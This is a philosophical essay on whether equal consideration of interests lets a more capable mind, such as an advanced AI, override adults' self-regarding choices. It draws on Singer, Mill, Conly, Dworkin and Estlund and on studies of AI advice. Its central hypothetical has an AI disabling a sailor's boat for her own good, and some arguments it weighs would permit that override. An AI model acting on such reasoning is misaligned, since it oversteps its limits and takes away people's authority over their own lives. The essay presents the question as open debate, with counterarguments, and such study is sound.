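# Whether equal consideration of interests permits more capable minds to override people's choices for their own good

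## Equal consideration of interests and paternalism

Under the principle of equal consideration of interests, like interests count equally, whoever has them. Paternalism is interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off for it. A state that makes motorcyclists wear helmets acts paternalistically if its reason is the riders' own safety. Philosophers have mostly discussed the two ideas separately, the principle in arguments about race, sex and the treatment of animals, and paternalism in arguments about law and medicine. Both are relevant to a mind far more capable than an ordinary adult's, such as an advanced AI system or a person with greatly enhanced intelligence. Such a mind might give everyone's interests equal weight and conclude that some people would do better if it made certain decisions for them. Moral philosophers do not agree on whether it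 could rightly act on that conclusion.

### What the principle requires

The philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known statement of the principle in *Practical Ethics*. He argues that anyone who thinks ethically has to take a point of view wider than their own, from which their interests cannot count for more simply because they are theirs. He concludes that moral deliberation should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone the action affects. As he puts it, "an interest is an interest, whoever's interest it may be". Suppose an act would affect just two people, and would harm one of them more than it helped the other. The principle counts against the act, even if we are fonder of the person it would help.

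The principle rules out discounting someone's pain because of their race or their ability. Singer illustrates the point about ability with an imaginary society that sorts people by intelligence test. Those who score above 125 own slaves, those between 100 and 125 are free but may not own any, and those below 100 are the slaves of the top group. The differences in ability are real, so the ranking can't be faulted for resting on a false belief. Singer objects instead that intelligence has nothing to do with many of the interests that matter most: avoiding pain, having food and shelter, enjoying friendship, and pursuing one's projects without unnecessary interference. Slavery frustrates these interests, and the owners' gains hardly compare with what the slaves lose.

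That argument works against slave-owners because they run other people's lives for their own benefit. It is much less clear that it works against a benevolent hierarchy, in which the top group runs the lives of those below for the sake of those below, and does it well. The same people would lose freedom and gain health or safety, and nobody's interests would count for less than anyone else's. Singer's list does include an interest in freedom, but only in avoiding *unnecessary* interference, and the rulers would reply that theirs was necessary.

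Equal weight also does not mean equal treatment. In another of Singer's examples, a rescuer with two doses of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gashed thigh. The first victim should get both doses, because even the second dose would relieve more pain than it would if given to the other victim. Applying the principle can even widen the gap in welfare between people. If medical supplies can save either a toe of someone who has already lost a leg or the whole leg of someone less badly hurt, they should go to the less badly hurt person, who has more to lose. Ability can also matter when it changes what is good for a person. Learning advanced mathematics at an early age may be good for gifted children and pointless or harmful for others. So a mind would not break the principle merely by treating people differently because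 they differed in judgement.

Singer thinks equal consideration of interests takes us most of the way to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever best furthers the interests of everyone affected. But he calls this argument persuasive rather than conclusive, and grants that ideals such as individual rights and justice can also be universal in the way ethics requires. Someone can therefore accept equal consideration and still hold that people's right to decide for themselves limits what others may do to serve their interests. A welfarist, who thinks only the well-being of individuals matters morally in itself, would have to explain any such right by the good it does.

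### What counts as an interest

An interest here means something that makes a being's life go better or worse for that being. Singer suggests counting anything people desire as an interest, unless it conflicts with their other desires. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists desire theories as one of three main families of theories of well-being.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, though they disagree about whether to count present desires, desires over a whole life, or the desires the person would still have if fully informed. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

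These accounts can imply opposite verdicts on the same intervention. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its users any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, without their knowing that they were connected to it. Suppose a well-meaning engineer connects a struggling novelist to it overnight, and she enjoys decades of seeming to write great books among seeming friends. If only pleasure and pain matter, the engineer has greatly benefited her. On a desire theory she is probably worse off, because she wanted to write a great novel and has not written one. A list that includes knowledge and friendship also counts against the machine, since she has lost her real friends and is wrong about nearly everything in her life.

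In Crisp's case of the orphan monk, a young man has trained as a monk since early childhood, and someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either life, so he chooses to stay. Whether making him leave would benefit him depends on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, it depends on where he would be happier. On an objective list theory, he might gain from leaving even if he never came to like it. Perhaps he would want to leave if he knew more, but Crisp points out that a desire theory has to be about desires people actually have. Giving someone a thing they would want only if better informed satisfies none of their desires. On that account, the helper would do better to start by describing the work to him, so that he might come to want it.

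A mind that predicted consequences perfectly would still need a view about which consequences are good for a person, and having that view would not give it permission to act. Crisp notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so one can believe that many people are badly wrong about what is good for them and still hold that nobody may interfere with their lives for that reason.

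### Paternalism and its kinds

Philosophers disagree about the exact boundaries of paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes three conditions. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, if:

- this interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, meaning roughly their ability to direct their life by their own judgement;
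- the other has not consented; and
- the first party does it only because of a belief that it will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote their good.

Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) describes a clear case. A Jehovah's Witness has refused blood products on religious grounds, and a physician who thinks the refusal mistaken gives them anyway during an operation, for the patient's good. The consent condition also covers people who have not refused, such as the novelist connected to the machine in her sleep, who neither agreed nor objected because she did not know.

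The condition about interference is harder to apply. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, and it is hard to see how the father interfered with the child's liberty. Ben-Moshe's wider condition includes interfering with someone's decision-making, so withholding information, spreading misinformation and manipulation generally can all be paternalistic.

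How broadly paternalism is defined matters a good deal when the paternalist is very capable, because such a mind might seldom need force. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend what they call nudges, changes in how choices are presented that predictably alter behaviour without removing options or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is an example. Designers of AI systems face the same issue in a milder form. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training language models for their users' well-being, recommends letting users choose how far a model pushes back and override it when they like, but acknowledges that defaults, labels and the framing of an interface can steer users even then. Overriding a choice that someone has made and still stands by is clearly paternalism, while steering of this kind is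 a borderline case.

*Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that interference can be justified only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way. Hard paternalists think that interference can sometimes be justified even when a competent adult chose voluntarily. The standard illustration of the soft view comes from John Stuart Mill, who opposed nearly all interference with adults for their own good. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. If a swimmer has read the warning, understands the currents, and wants to swim at a beach without a lifeguard, only a hard paternalist would keep her out of the water for her own safety.

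Weak paternalists would interfere only with the means people choose, and only when those means are likely to defeat the people's own ends. They would make a driver wear a seatbelt, for example, if the driver really prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends that they consider mistaken or irrational. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if she understands the danger and prefers the wind in her hair. In Dworkin's examples, a weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps out of a window expecting to float gently to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important.

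The two distinctions are easy to confuse, partly because writers use the terms differently. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, an article on the definition of hard paternalism, uses "strong" as a synonym for "hard" and "weak" as a synonym for "soft". Dworkin uses the two pairs for different distinctions, so an act can be both hard and weak. A driver who values safety and knows the statistics but leaves the belt off out of laziness has probably chosen voluntarily, so forcing the driver to wear it is hard paternalism. It is also weak, because it serves the driver's own end.

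Writers on the subject mostly regard soft paternalism as uncontroversial, but that may depend on who is judging. People make few choices with full knowledge, and to a mind that could foresee far more than they do, many of them might look like the man stepping onto the bridge. A soft paternalist therefore has to say how much ignorance justifies interfering, and whether to measure it against what ordinary adults know or what the best-informed mind available knows.

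A paternalist can sometimes correct a person's ends by appealing to that person's own values. Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., a forty-two-year-old paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days after the accident, with full capacity to decide, he asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined just such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life. An intern who argues for refusing his request can appeal to values that Mr R. has long lived by, which Ben-Moshe calls "internal" paternalism. The physician who overrode the Jehovah's Witness could appeal only to other people's values, which makes that case "external" paternalism. Ben-Moshe considers internal paternalism easier to justify, although it still interferes with what Mr R. now wants.

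### More capable minds, and three questions about them

A more capable mind here means an AI system or enhanced being that reasons and predicts much better than ordinary adults, including about what is good for them. This excludes a chess program, and also a brilliant surgeon with no special insight into how patients should live. The gap could in principle be enormous. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers minds that surpass ours as dramatically as ours surpass those of sea turtles, which could never understand cryptocurrency. The definition concerns only ability, so it leaves open whether the mind is conscious. That the mind accepts equal consideration is a separate assumption.

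Practical versions of the problem arise in much less extreme cases. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI designed to support human flourishing, raises the questions of when a system might acceptably constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

Someone who thinks that a more capable mind should make decisions for people might be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own argument.

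Schwitzgebel takes seriously the possibility that a more capable mind's interests count for more than ours, though he also sets out the reply that anyone above a certain threshold of ability has full and equal moral standing. Under Singer's principle, greater ability doesn't give a being's interests extra weight, although a being with stronger interests could have more at stake. Either way, the claim gives little support to paternalism, which requires a reason to override people for their own sake. If the mind's interests did outweigh ours, that might be a reason to sacrifice our interests to its own.

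**It knows better.** This is a claim about facts and, less obviously, about values. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) points out that nearly every important decision, personal or political, involves trade-offs between good things, and that scientific knowledge alone cannot settle how much of one to give up for another. Dahl doubts that any group of people has the expertise to settle these trade-offs for everybody else. The definition grants that a more capable mind is the better judge of what is good for a person. This is a generous assumption, but making it shows what would still be in dispute.

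Dahl imagines a small group of citizens who sincerely accept that everyone's good counts equally. They ask for sole control of the government because they know better than most how to achieve the common good. Plato called such rulers guardians, and Dahl's point is that equal consideration alone does not rule them out. He disputes that their expertise entitles them to power: "Knowledge is one thing; power is another." A physician may know far better than the patient which treatment would work, but that does not mean the physician should decide whether the patient has it.

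Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, gives the mistake a name, the expert/boss fallacy, and a retort: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate, Estlund observes, comes mainly from the patient's consent. Thomas Jefferson had made a similar point about rights two centuries earlier, in a letter to Henri Grégoire of 1809 about the abilities of black people. Newton's superior understanding, Jefferson wrote, did not make him lord of the person or property of others. (Jefferson owned slaves.)

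What follows concerns only this last claim. Estlund's retort shows that superior knowledge needs some further premise before it yields a right to decide, but it does not refute the claim, because a defender of paternalism may have such a premise to offer. Dahl and Estlund are also writing about governments, whose decisions bind everyone, while the swimmer's choice mainly affects her. For personal choices, Dahl describes a presumption that adults should judge their own good unless there is a highly convincing case to the contrary. Setting that presumption aside for a particular adult requires an independent finding, such as a court's, that the person lacks a normal capacity to look after themselves. The swimmer has that capacity, so the more capable mind would have to argue that it may override her choice because its own capacity is so much greater.

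## The argument that a better judge may override a person's choices

Being a better judge gives the mind a reason to override people only if it ought to use its judgement for their good whether or not they agree. Someone who starts from equal consideration of interests might supply that link as follows:

1. Like interests count alike, whoever has them.
2. One ought to do whatever best serves everyone's interests, weighed in that way.
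3. In some self-regarding choices, meaning choices whose effects fall mainly on the chooser and on others who consent, overriding the chooser serves the chooser best and harms nobody else.
4. A more capable mind can reliably identify these choices.
5. So a more capable mind may override people in these choices, and perhaps must.

Suppose Ana, a competent adult, plans to sail alone across an ocean. She knows the dangers, nobody depends on her, and no rescuer will have to take any risk for her. A more capable mind has advised her against the voyage, but she still intends to go. The mind judges that her life will be worth 60 to her if she sails and 80 if it stops her, a gain of 20. It could stop her by disabling her boat.

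The scores of 60 and 80 are only illustrative, since nobody has a scale for measuring lives. They cover everything that makes Ana's life better or worse for her, including her disappointment at staying ashore, but leave out any value that deciding for herself may have in itself. The mind could be wrong about either score, but we can assume for now that it is right.

### What equal consideration contributes

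The principle of equal consideration mainly governs comparisons between people, and only Ana's interests are at stake here. It forbids the mind to discount her 20 because she is less intelligent, or to stop her for its own convenience. It does not imply that anyone may secure the 20 for her by overriding her choice. Someone who opposed all interference with competent adults' self-regarding choices would also be counting everyone's interests equally.

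A defender of overriding might appeal to Singer's view that equal consideration can lead to different rights for different beings. *All Animals are Equal* points out that campaigners for equality between the sexes need not demand a right to abortion for men, who cannot have one, and that it makes no sense to talk of a pig's right to vote. Perhaps ordinary adults living alongside a far more capable mind would have as little use for a right to run their own lives. But Ana can decide whether to sail, whereas a pig cannot vote at all. She differs from the mind only in how well she decides, and the dispute is about whether that difference is enough to take away her right to decide.

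### The maximising premise

The argument depends mostly on the premise that one ought to do whatever best serves everyone's interests. This premise combines welfarism with a duty to produce as much well-being as possible. If Ana's well-being would be 60 if she acted on her choice and 80 if the mind stopped her, and nobody else is affected, anyone who accepts the premise must conclude that the mind ought to stop her. The fact that the decision was hers matters only through its effects on someone's well-being.

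An egalitarian may reject this premise while accepting equal consideration. Suppose one policy would leave two people with welfare levels of 100 and 20, and another would leave them both at 55. A maximiser prefers the first because total welfare is 120 rather than 110. An egalitarian may prefer the second because they think inequality is bad in itself, without thinking that either person matters more than the other.

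That egalitarian might still let the mind stop Ana, since her extra 20 costs nobody else anything. Justifying this would take only the much weaker premise that one may make a person better off if nobody ends up worse off. That premise would permit the mind to stop her but not require it to. It also depends on measuring well-being separately from what people currently prefer. Economists often judge whether people are better off by their preferences, and Ana prefers to sail. Other egalitarians care more about authority than about shares of well-being. They think each adult has the same authority over their own life, and that Ana does not lose hers just because someone else would use it better.

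Dworkin considers even the weaker premise too strong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls it very implausible that anyone may do an act just because it benefits one person and harms no one else. He thinks any sensible view has to distinguish good done at people's request from good forced on them. A maximiser can reply that the 80 already accounts for the unpleasantness of being forced. Dworkin is relying on a moral judgement about the means themselves, which many people share but a thoroughgoing welfarist does not.

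### Why protections against sacrifice do not help Ana

The best-known objections to maximising concern the sacrifice of one person for others. If a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth and giving them the organs, this might produce the most well-being overall, but most people think it would be monstrous. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarians fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because they get the benefit themselves. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if one person's gain could make up for another's loss.

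Ana, however, is one person, and the mind proposes to trade a loss of hers for a larger gain of her own, as a dentist's patient does. The philosopher Richard Arneson observes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a person's right not to suffer paternalistic interference is only ever weighed against that same person's good, because interference to protect other people would not be paternalistic. Protections for minorities against majorities, or for workers against exploitation, do not help Ana either, because they are directed at people who gain at someone else's expense. Robert Nozick, who based individual rights on the separateness of persons, accepted that getting from a ban on sacrificing people for others to a ban on forcing them for their own benefit takes further steps.

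Treating Ana at thirty and Ana at seventy as different people might show that stopping her sacrifices one person for another, but it also strengthens the case for interference. The economist Edward Glaeser (2006), in *Paternalism and Psychology*, notes that paternalism aimed at weak self-control always trades people's welfare at one time against their welfare at another. Stopping Ana might likewise take an adventure from the younger woman to give the older one more years. But if the older Ana counts as somebody else, the younger one is about to put another person at risk without her consent, and stopping the voyage starts to look like ordinary protection of a third party. A better defense of her freedom to sail would appeal to something that belongs to Ana as a whole, such as an interest in deciding for herself or a right to do so.

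### Conly's case for coercion

*Against Autonomy*, by the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013), is the fullest recent defence of forcing people to do what is good for them. Her evidence bears on the claim that overriding people sometimes serves them best, which is only assumed in Ana's case. She begins with someone about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. Conly would tell him what it was and, if he refused to believe her, pull his arm away. She thinks many ordinary choices are essentially like this, because people do things that are gravely bad for them only through an error in thinking.

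Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented many such errors. People are more likely to choose a medical procedure when told it has a 20 per cent chance of success than when told it has an 80 per cent chance of failure. They think they are less likely than others to suffer misfortunes, even random ones such as being struck by lightning. Smokers may reason that because their first ten cigarettes did no harm, another ten years of smoking won't either.

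According to Conly, high stakes don't reliably make people careful either. Almost everyone wants to retire and live decently. Yet employees tend to stay in a pension plan if their company enrols them automatically and to stay out if they have to sign up, even when signing up is easy. Those who stay out have nothing against the plan but don't get round to joining it.

Conly doubts that gentler methods are enough. After years of warnings and taxes, about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked when she was writing. She considers nudges the worst of both worlds, because they manipulate people and still leave them free to choose badly. She would make cigarettes illegal, have restaurants serve smaller portions, and limit how much debt people can run up. No area of choice is off limits in principle, on her view, but a coercive measure has to meet four conditions:

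- The activity really does conflict with people's own long-term ends.
- The measure works, both in reducing the activity and in bringing about the benefit. Prohibition did not end drinking, and a ban on cupcakes would be pointless if people ate layer cake instead.
- The benefits are greater than the costs, including the psychological costs.
- No other method would achieve the aim more efficiently.

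Conly's paternalism is hard but also weak in Dworkin's sense, because she would coerce competent adults only to correct their means to their own ends. She can't understand why anyone enjoys collecting licence plates, but she wouldn't stop them. If crossing an ocean is what Ana most wants from her life, and she would accept a shorter life to do it, Conly has no ground for stopping her. If Ana chiefly wants to reach old age and is going because she underestimates her own risk from storms, Conly might have one. So Conly's case supports stopping Ana only if the 80 is higher by the standard of Ana's own ends. The numbered argument has no such limit, and a mind that believed in an objective list of goods could reach 80 by counting things Ana doesn't care about.

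It is also easy to be mistaken about people's goals. In a review of *Against Autonomy*, Denbow (2014) objects that Conly lists looking attractive by popular standards as one of the goals that smaller portions would serve, although some people deliberately reject those standards. A law that applies to everyone has to rest on such assumptions, but a mind that knew Ana well might not need them.

The efficiency condition applies to any maximiser, even one who rejects the rest of Conly's view. If the mind could persuade Ana to wait for a better season and fit out her boat properly, the voyage might bring her life up to 85, and then stopping her would no longer be best. A very capable mind would often have options like this, so it may face fewer cases than a government does in which only force would work.

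Conly would not let experts arrange marriages or bar people from careers, partly because nobody can predict well enough who will be happy together or who has talent. A film studio once dismissed Fred Astaire as unable to sing or act, and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejections. A mind that predicted much better would weaken this reason for restraint. Conly's other reason, that people suffer a great loss when they are denied the partner or job they wanted, would still stand. It may also apply to Ana, since sailing solo is more like pursuing a dream job than like smoking.

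Conly also denies that her evidence justifies giving one group autocratic power over others, because the weaknesses it reveals are common to all human beings. She wants a democratically elected government to pass the paternalistic laws. But this reasoning would not apply to a mind free of those weaknesses. Anyone who wanted to deny such a mind power over Ana would need a different reason, such as Dahl's and Estlund's point that knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

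### Whether "regulators err too" applies to a more capable mind

Critics of Conly's kind of paternalism most often reply that the people overriding others' choices would make mistakes too. Cooper, in *Behavioral Economics and Biased Regulators*, makes this point about government policy in general. Glaeser goes further, arguing that evidence of human error should make people trust government decisions less, because consumers have stronger incentives to get their own purchases right than officials have to get them right for others. He adds that a company that wants to spread a false belief can persuade a handful of officials more cheaply than millions of customers, and that people have less reason to take care when choosing a leader than when buying things for themselves.

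Glaeser cites experiments in which incentives reduced error. In one, paying people five cents for each right answer made their predictions more accurate. In another, higher stakes halved people's tendency to go along with a group's wrong answers when the task was easy. These results are in some tension with Conly's claim about high stakes, though both writers may be partly right, since a small reward for concentrating now is very different from a pension decades away. Glaeser grants that his models are far from definitive and that governments sometimes decide better.

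Conly answers that the official is also less tempted. People writing a shopping list at home plan to buy fruit and vegetables, but in the shop the smell of cupcakes tempts them. A buyer daydreaming about parties in a house she can't afford has more to lose than her legislator does, but she is also much more inclined to fool herself. Lobbying threatens every kind of law, and Conly would rather limit it than give up legislating. She concedes that bad laws are hard to undo. Her example is the American prohibition of marijuana, which she blames on unfounded fears of violence and on moral disapproval, not on mistaken concern for users. That is only partly reassuring, because legislators can pass off disapproval as concern, and Conly admits that the two are not always easy to distinguish.

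Much of the critics' reply does not apply to a more capable mind. Dworkin notes that if nobody can tell beneficial interference from harmful interference in advance, there may be good reason to forbid all of it. That reason would not apply to a mind that can tell them apart. In their book *Escaping Paternalism*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman also object that behavioural science is not advanced enough to guide policy. They doubt, for instance, that laboratory findings hold in other settings, as Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* recounts. This, too, is a limit on what people know at present. Like Conly's legislator, the mind would also not feel the temptation that the person choosing feels.

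Real AI systems may not fit the definition. In *Liberal AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) favours "Choice Engines", AI tools that would help people overcome missing information and bias while leaving them largely free to choose. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper on the same proposal, warns that such tools might show behavioural biases themselves.

A mind that accepted equal consideration would care about Ana's 20 as much as about anyone's, so weak incentives should not be a problem. Glaeser's worry about persuasion still applies, however well the mind reasons, because the people who built or ran it might have other aims, and by altering a single system they could change what happened to millions of people. Sunstein warns that ill-informed or self-interested actors might take over choice engines in this way. An error in the system could also recur in every life it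 managed, whereas people choosing separately would make some different mistakes. These are strong reasons against giving any actual system the power to stop Ana, but they do not show that a reliable mind nobody had tampered with would wrong her by stopping her.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, questions whether any mind could be reliable in this way. It argues that people learn what is good for them partly by making choices, and that an AI would have to live someone's life to replace their part in that learning. If that is right, Ana can find out some of what would make the voyage good or bad for her only by going, and the mind's 60 is a guess about it.

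## Mill's case for liberty and what it depends on

The idea that people learn what is good for them partly by making choices goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he used it, among other arguments, to argue that nobody may force a competent adult to do something for that adult's own good. Others may reason with the adult, warn him or beg him to stop, but they may compel him only to protect someone else. Mill claims to rest this on utility rather than on any "abstract right" to liberty. He treats utility as the final test of every ethical question, but in a broad sense, "grounded on the permanent interests of a man as a progressive being". On his view, even someone who cares only about well-being should let Ana sail. If he is right, the maximising premise does not lead to paternalism, because overriding people hardly ever does them good on balance.

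### Whether people know their own good best

Mill's most familiar argument is that each person cares most about their own well-being and knows most about it. Others, he says, have only a trifling interest in how our lives go unless they are strongly attached to us, and the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Outsiders must rely on general presumptions about what is good for people, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the case.

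Mill says the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. When a majority makes rules about how people treat one another, it is at least judging its own interests, but on personal conduct it has only an opinion about what is good for other people. Often it doesn't even consider their good, since many people treat their distaste for how others live as an injury to themselves.

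Most of this argument is about neighbours and legislators. Like the objections to Conly's officials, it has much less force against a mind that cared about Ana and knew her well. Mill compares a life to a pair of boots, which won't fit unless they are made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. A more capable mind could know Ana well enough to work out what kind of life would suit her.

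Ana's knowledge of her own feelings is harder to replace, because she feels the pull of the voyage directly, while the mind has to infer it from what she says and does. But she can't find out by introspection what five weeks alone at sea will be like. Mill partly concedes this point in *Principles of Political Economy*, which Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*, an essay older than the encyclopedia entry of the same name. Mill gives exceptions to the rule that people judge their own interests best. One is education, because people who lack it judge its value poorly. Another is an irrevocable decision about what will be best for oneself at some distant time. Mill thinks people's judgement deserves the benefit of the doubt only when it rests on actual, and especially present, experience. By that standard, Ana's judgement deserves less deference on her first crossing than on her tenth, though it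 deserves more if she can turn back after a week.

Dworkin also quotes two of Mill's critics. The Victorian jurist James Fitzjames Stephen complained that Mill never proved that most adults know their interests well enough, or pursue them steadily enough, for compulsion to be useless. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought Mill credited the average person with the psychology of a middle-aged man whose desires are settled and hard to manipulate. Sunstein, reviewing Conly's book in The New York Review of Books, says that whether Mill's claim is true is largely an empirical question. His later paper, *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), describes how evidence of human error has divided the field. Coercive paternalists such as Conly think it undermines Mill's principle and supports bans, libertarian paternalists think it supports nudges, and antipaternalists remain opposed.

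### How often an override has to be right

Mill's claims about knowledge and error amount to a bet on the odds. Suppose a correct override gains a person G, a mistaken one loses them L, and the mind is right with probability p. Overriding does good on average only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

p > L / (G + L)

In Ana's case G is 20, the difference between 60 at sea and 80 ashore. But the mind might have misjudged the voyage. Suppose that if it did, sailing would have been worth 110 to her, so she loses 30 by being kept ashore at 80. For overriding her to benefit her on average, the mind's probability of being right must then be above 30/50, or 0.6. At exactly 0.6, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 12. If the mind were right nine times in ten, people like Ana would gain 15 each on average, and if it were right half the time, they would lose 5 each.

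Mill puts the public at about the second level. He says its opinion about other people's personal conduct is "quite as likely to be wrong as right", and at those odds overriding a choice is worthwhile only when the gain from a correct override, G, is greater than the loss from a mistaken one, L. Dworkin, proposing a burden of proof for paternalistic laws, suggests that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. If we treat that as a ratio of loss to gain, L is at least twice G, and the required probability of being right rises to two-thirds or more. But as long as L is finite and G is more than zero, some probability short of certainty will be high enough. This kind of calculation can therefore show that the neighbours Mill describes should leave Ana alone without showing that a much better judge should.

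### What studies of AI advice have measured

Ana's mind is reliable by stipulation. Whether any existing AI system judges people's good better than they do is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread because predicting what someone will choose is different from knowing what would improve their life. Cosmos Institute, in its reply to Sunstein, imagines a system that predicts a person will eat sensibly all day and badly at ten at night. Calling the late meal a mistake also requires a view about which of the person's wants should prevail.

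An AI system can get better at predicting people's choices even as their lives get worse. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that AI systems may shape the preferences they observe, for instance when a platform learns which emotional states keep people engaged and then personalises its persuasion. Such a system could predict its users' choices very well because it had helped to produce them.

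The most direct evidence about well-being comes from a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of the 2,302 participants, a representative sample of people in Britain, spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, and more than 60 per cent said so even when the advice was high-stakes. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, and immediately after the conversation it had been slightly worse.

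People whose chatbot had their personal details did a little better at follow-up than those whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group, so people ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The trial tested one short conversation with a model released in May 2024, and models have improved greatly since, so it is weak evidence about what current systems could do for people. It does show that people can follow advice readily without gaining much from it.

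Other studies measure outcomes less closely tied to well-being. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared language models' advice on personal problems with the best answers from online crowds. People preferred the models' advice even though they could more easily tell that an AI had written it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or decided without advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, and donated similar amounts in every group.

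Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, is almost the opposite of paternalism. Myra Cheng, a Stanford researcher, worries that sycophantic advice lets people avoid friction that would be good for their relationships (Stanford, 2026). People may like advice partly because it flatters them, so their liking it is poor evidence that the adviser knows what is good for them.

Financial advice is easier to score. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a simulation by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who collected prompts from 1,000 people and gave them to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They then simulated the lives, from age 22 to 90, of people who followed the advice. The simulated people came closer than real people do to what standard economic models recommend, with steadier spending and more diversified investments. The AI models were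 worse at adjusting spending after a sudden change in income. They also recommended fewer shares when a prompt included the words "I am a woman". This may be a reasonable guess about preferences or a bias from the training data, but in either case it is the sort of general presumption that Mill warned about.

This is probably the best evidence that current systems can improve on people's own decisions, but it depends on accepting the economists' standard. Someone who saves more in their thirties has less to spend then, and the simulation can't show whether that person would have preferred to have the money at that age.

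In *Brave New World*, Sunstein (2025) thinks AI choice engines might greatly improve welfare by reducing "internalities", the harms that people impose on their future selves. One of his reasons for preserving freedom of choice is that people care about different things. That reason weakens as the engines get better at working out what each person cares about. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein also appeals to autonomy and dignity, and better personalisation doesn't weaken those reasons in the same way.

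None of these studies compares how people's lives go when an AI system decides for them with how they go when they decide for themselves. Researchers would have to randomly assign real decisions to either the system or the person, then follow people for years. Few ethics boards would allow that for a decision as serious as Ana's voyage.

### What an override costs even when it is right

Mill has other arguments that don't depend on the judge making mistakes. To include them in the calculation, let C stand for what a person loses through being overridden at all, whether or not the mind is right. The condition becomes:

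p > (L + C) / (G + L)

If C is 5, the probability that the mind is right about Ana has to be above 0.7. If C is 20, the required probability is 1, so stopping her brings her no net benefit even if the mind is infallible. A welfarist defence of liberty therefore works against a much better judge only if C is large.

Mill's first reason for giving great weight to people's interest in choosing for themselves is that they develop by choosing. He compares perception, judgement and self-control to muscles, which improve only through use. Someone who lets the world choose their plan of life, he says, needs only an ape's talent for imitation. He argues that people should do some things themselves as a form of mental education, even though they may do them less well than government officials would. This is a large part of his case for juries and local self-government.

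A better judge could agree with all of this and still stop Ana. A sensible parent lets a child make minor mistakes but prevents serious ones, and a more capable mind could override a few of people's choices while leaving them thousands to practise on. Ana would lose little practice by losing one choice. Mill's argument is much stronger against a mind that intervenes often, since he thinks people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves.

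Mill values the exercise of judgement as more than a means to choosing well, because he thinks it matters what people are like as well as what they do. If it were only a means, and something else could choose better for people, it might seem no great loss if their judgement weakened, just as few people mind being bad at arithmetic now that they have calculators. Mill writes that even if machines in human form could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, it would be a considerable loss to replace even the imperfect men and women of his day with them. He devotes a chapter of *On Liberty* to individuality as one of the elements of well-being, which makes living by one's own plan part of a good life. A person's "own mode of laying out his existence is the best", he writes, because it is his own.

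This argument still holds when a better judge is available, because however well the mind plans Ana's life, the plan won't be hers. The scores of 60 and 80 left out this kind of value, so they may underrate the voyage. But if individuality is only one element of well-being, other elements can outweigh it, and people can disagree about how much it counts. It might be worth more than 20 points to Ana when she is choosing a voyage she has dreamed of for years, and much less when she is deciding whether to wear a seatbelt.

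### Experiments that other people learn from

Mill also thinks others gain when people live as they choose. "Experiments of living" show in practice what different ways of life are worth, and the few that succeed may become customs. He thinks failures are useful too, which is his reply to the common argument for interference that people who live badly set a bad example. If the conduct really is harmful, he argues, onlookers will also see its painful consequences, so the example should do more good than harm.

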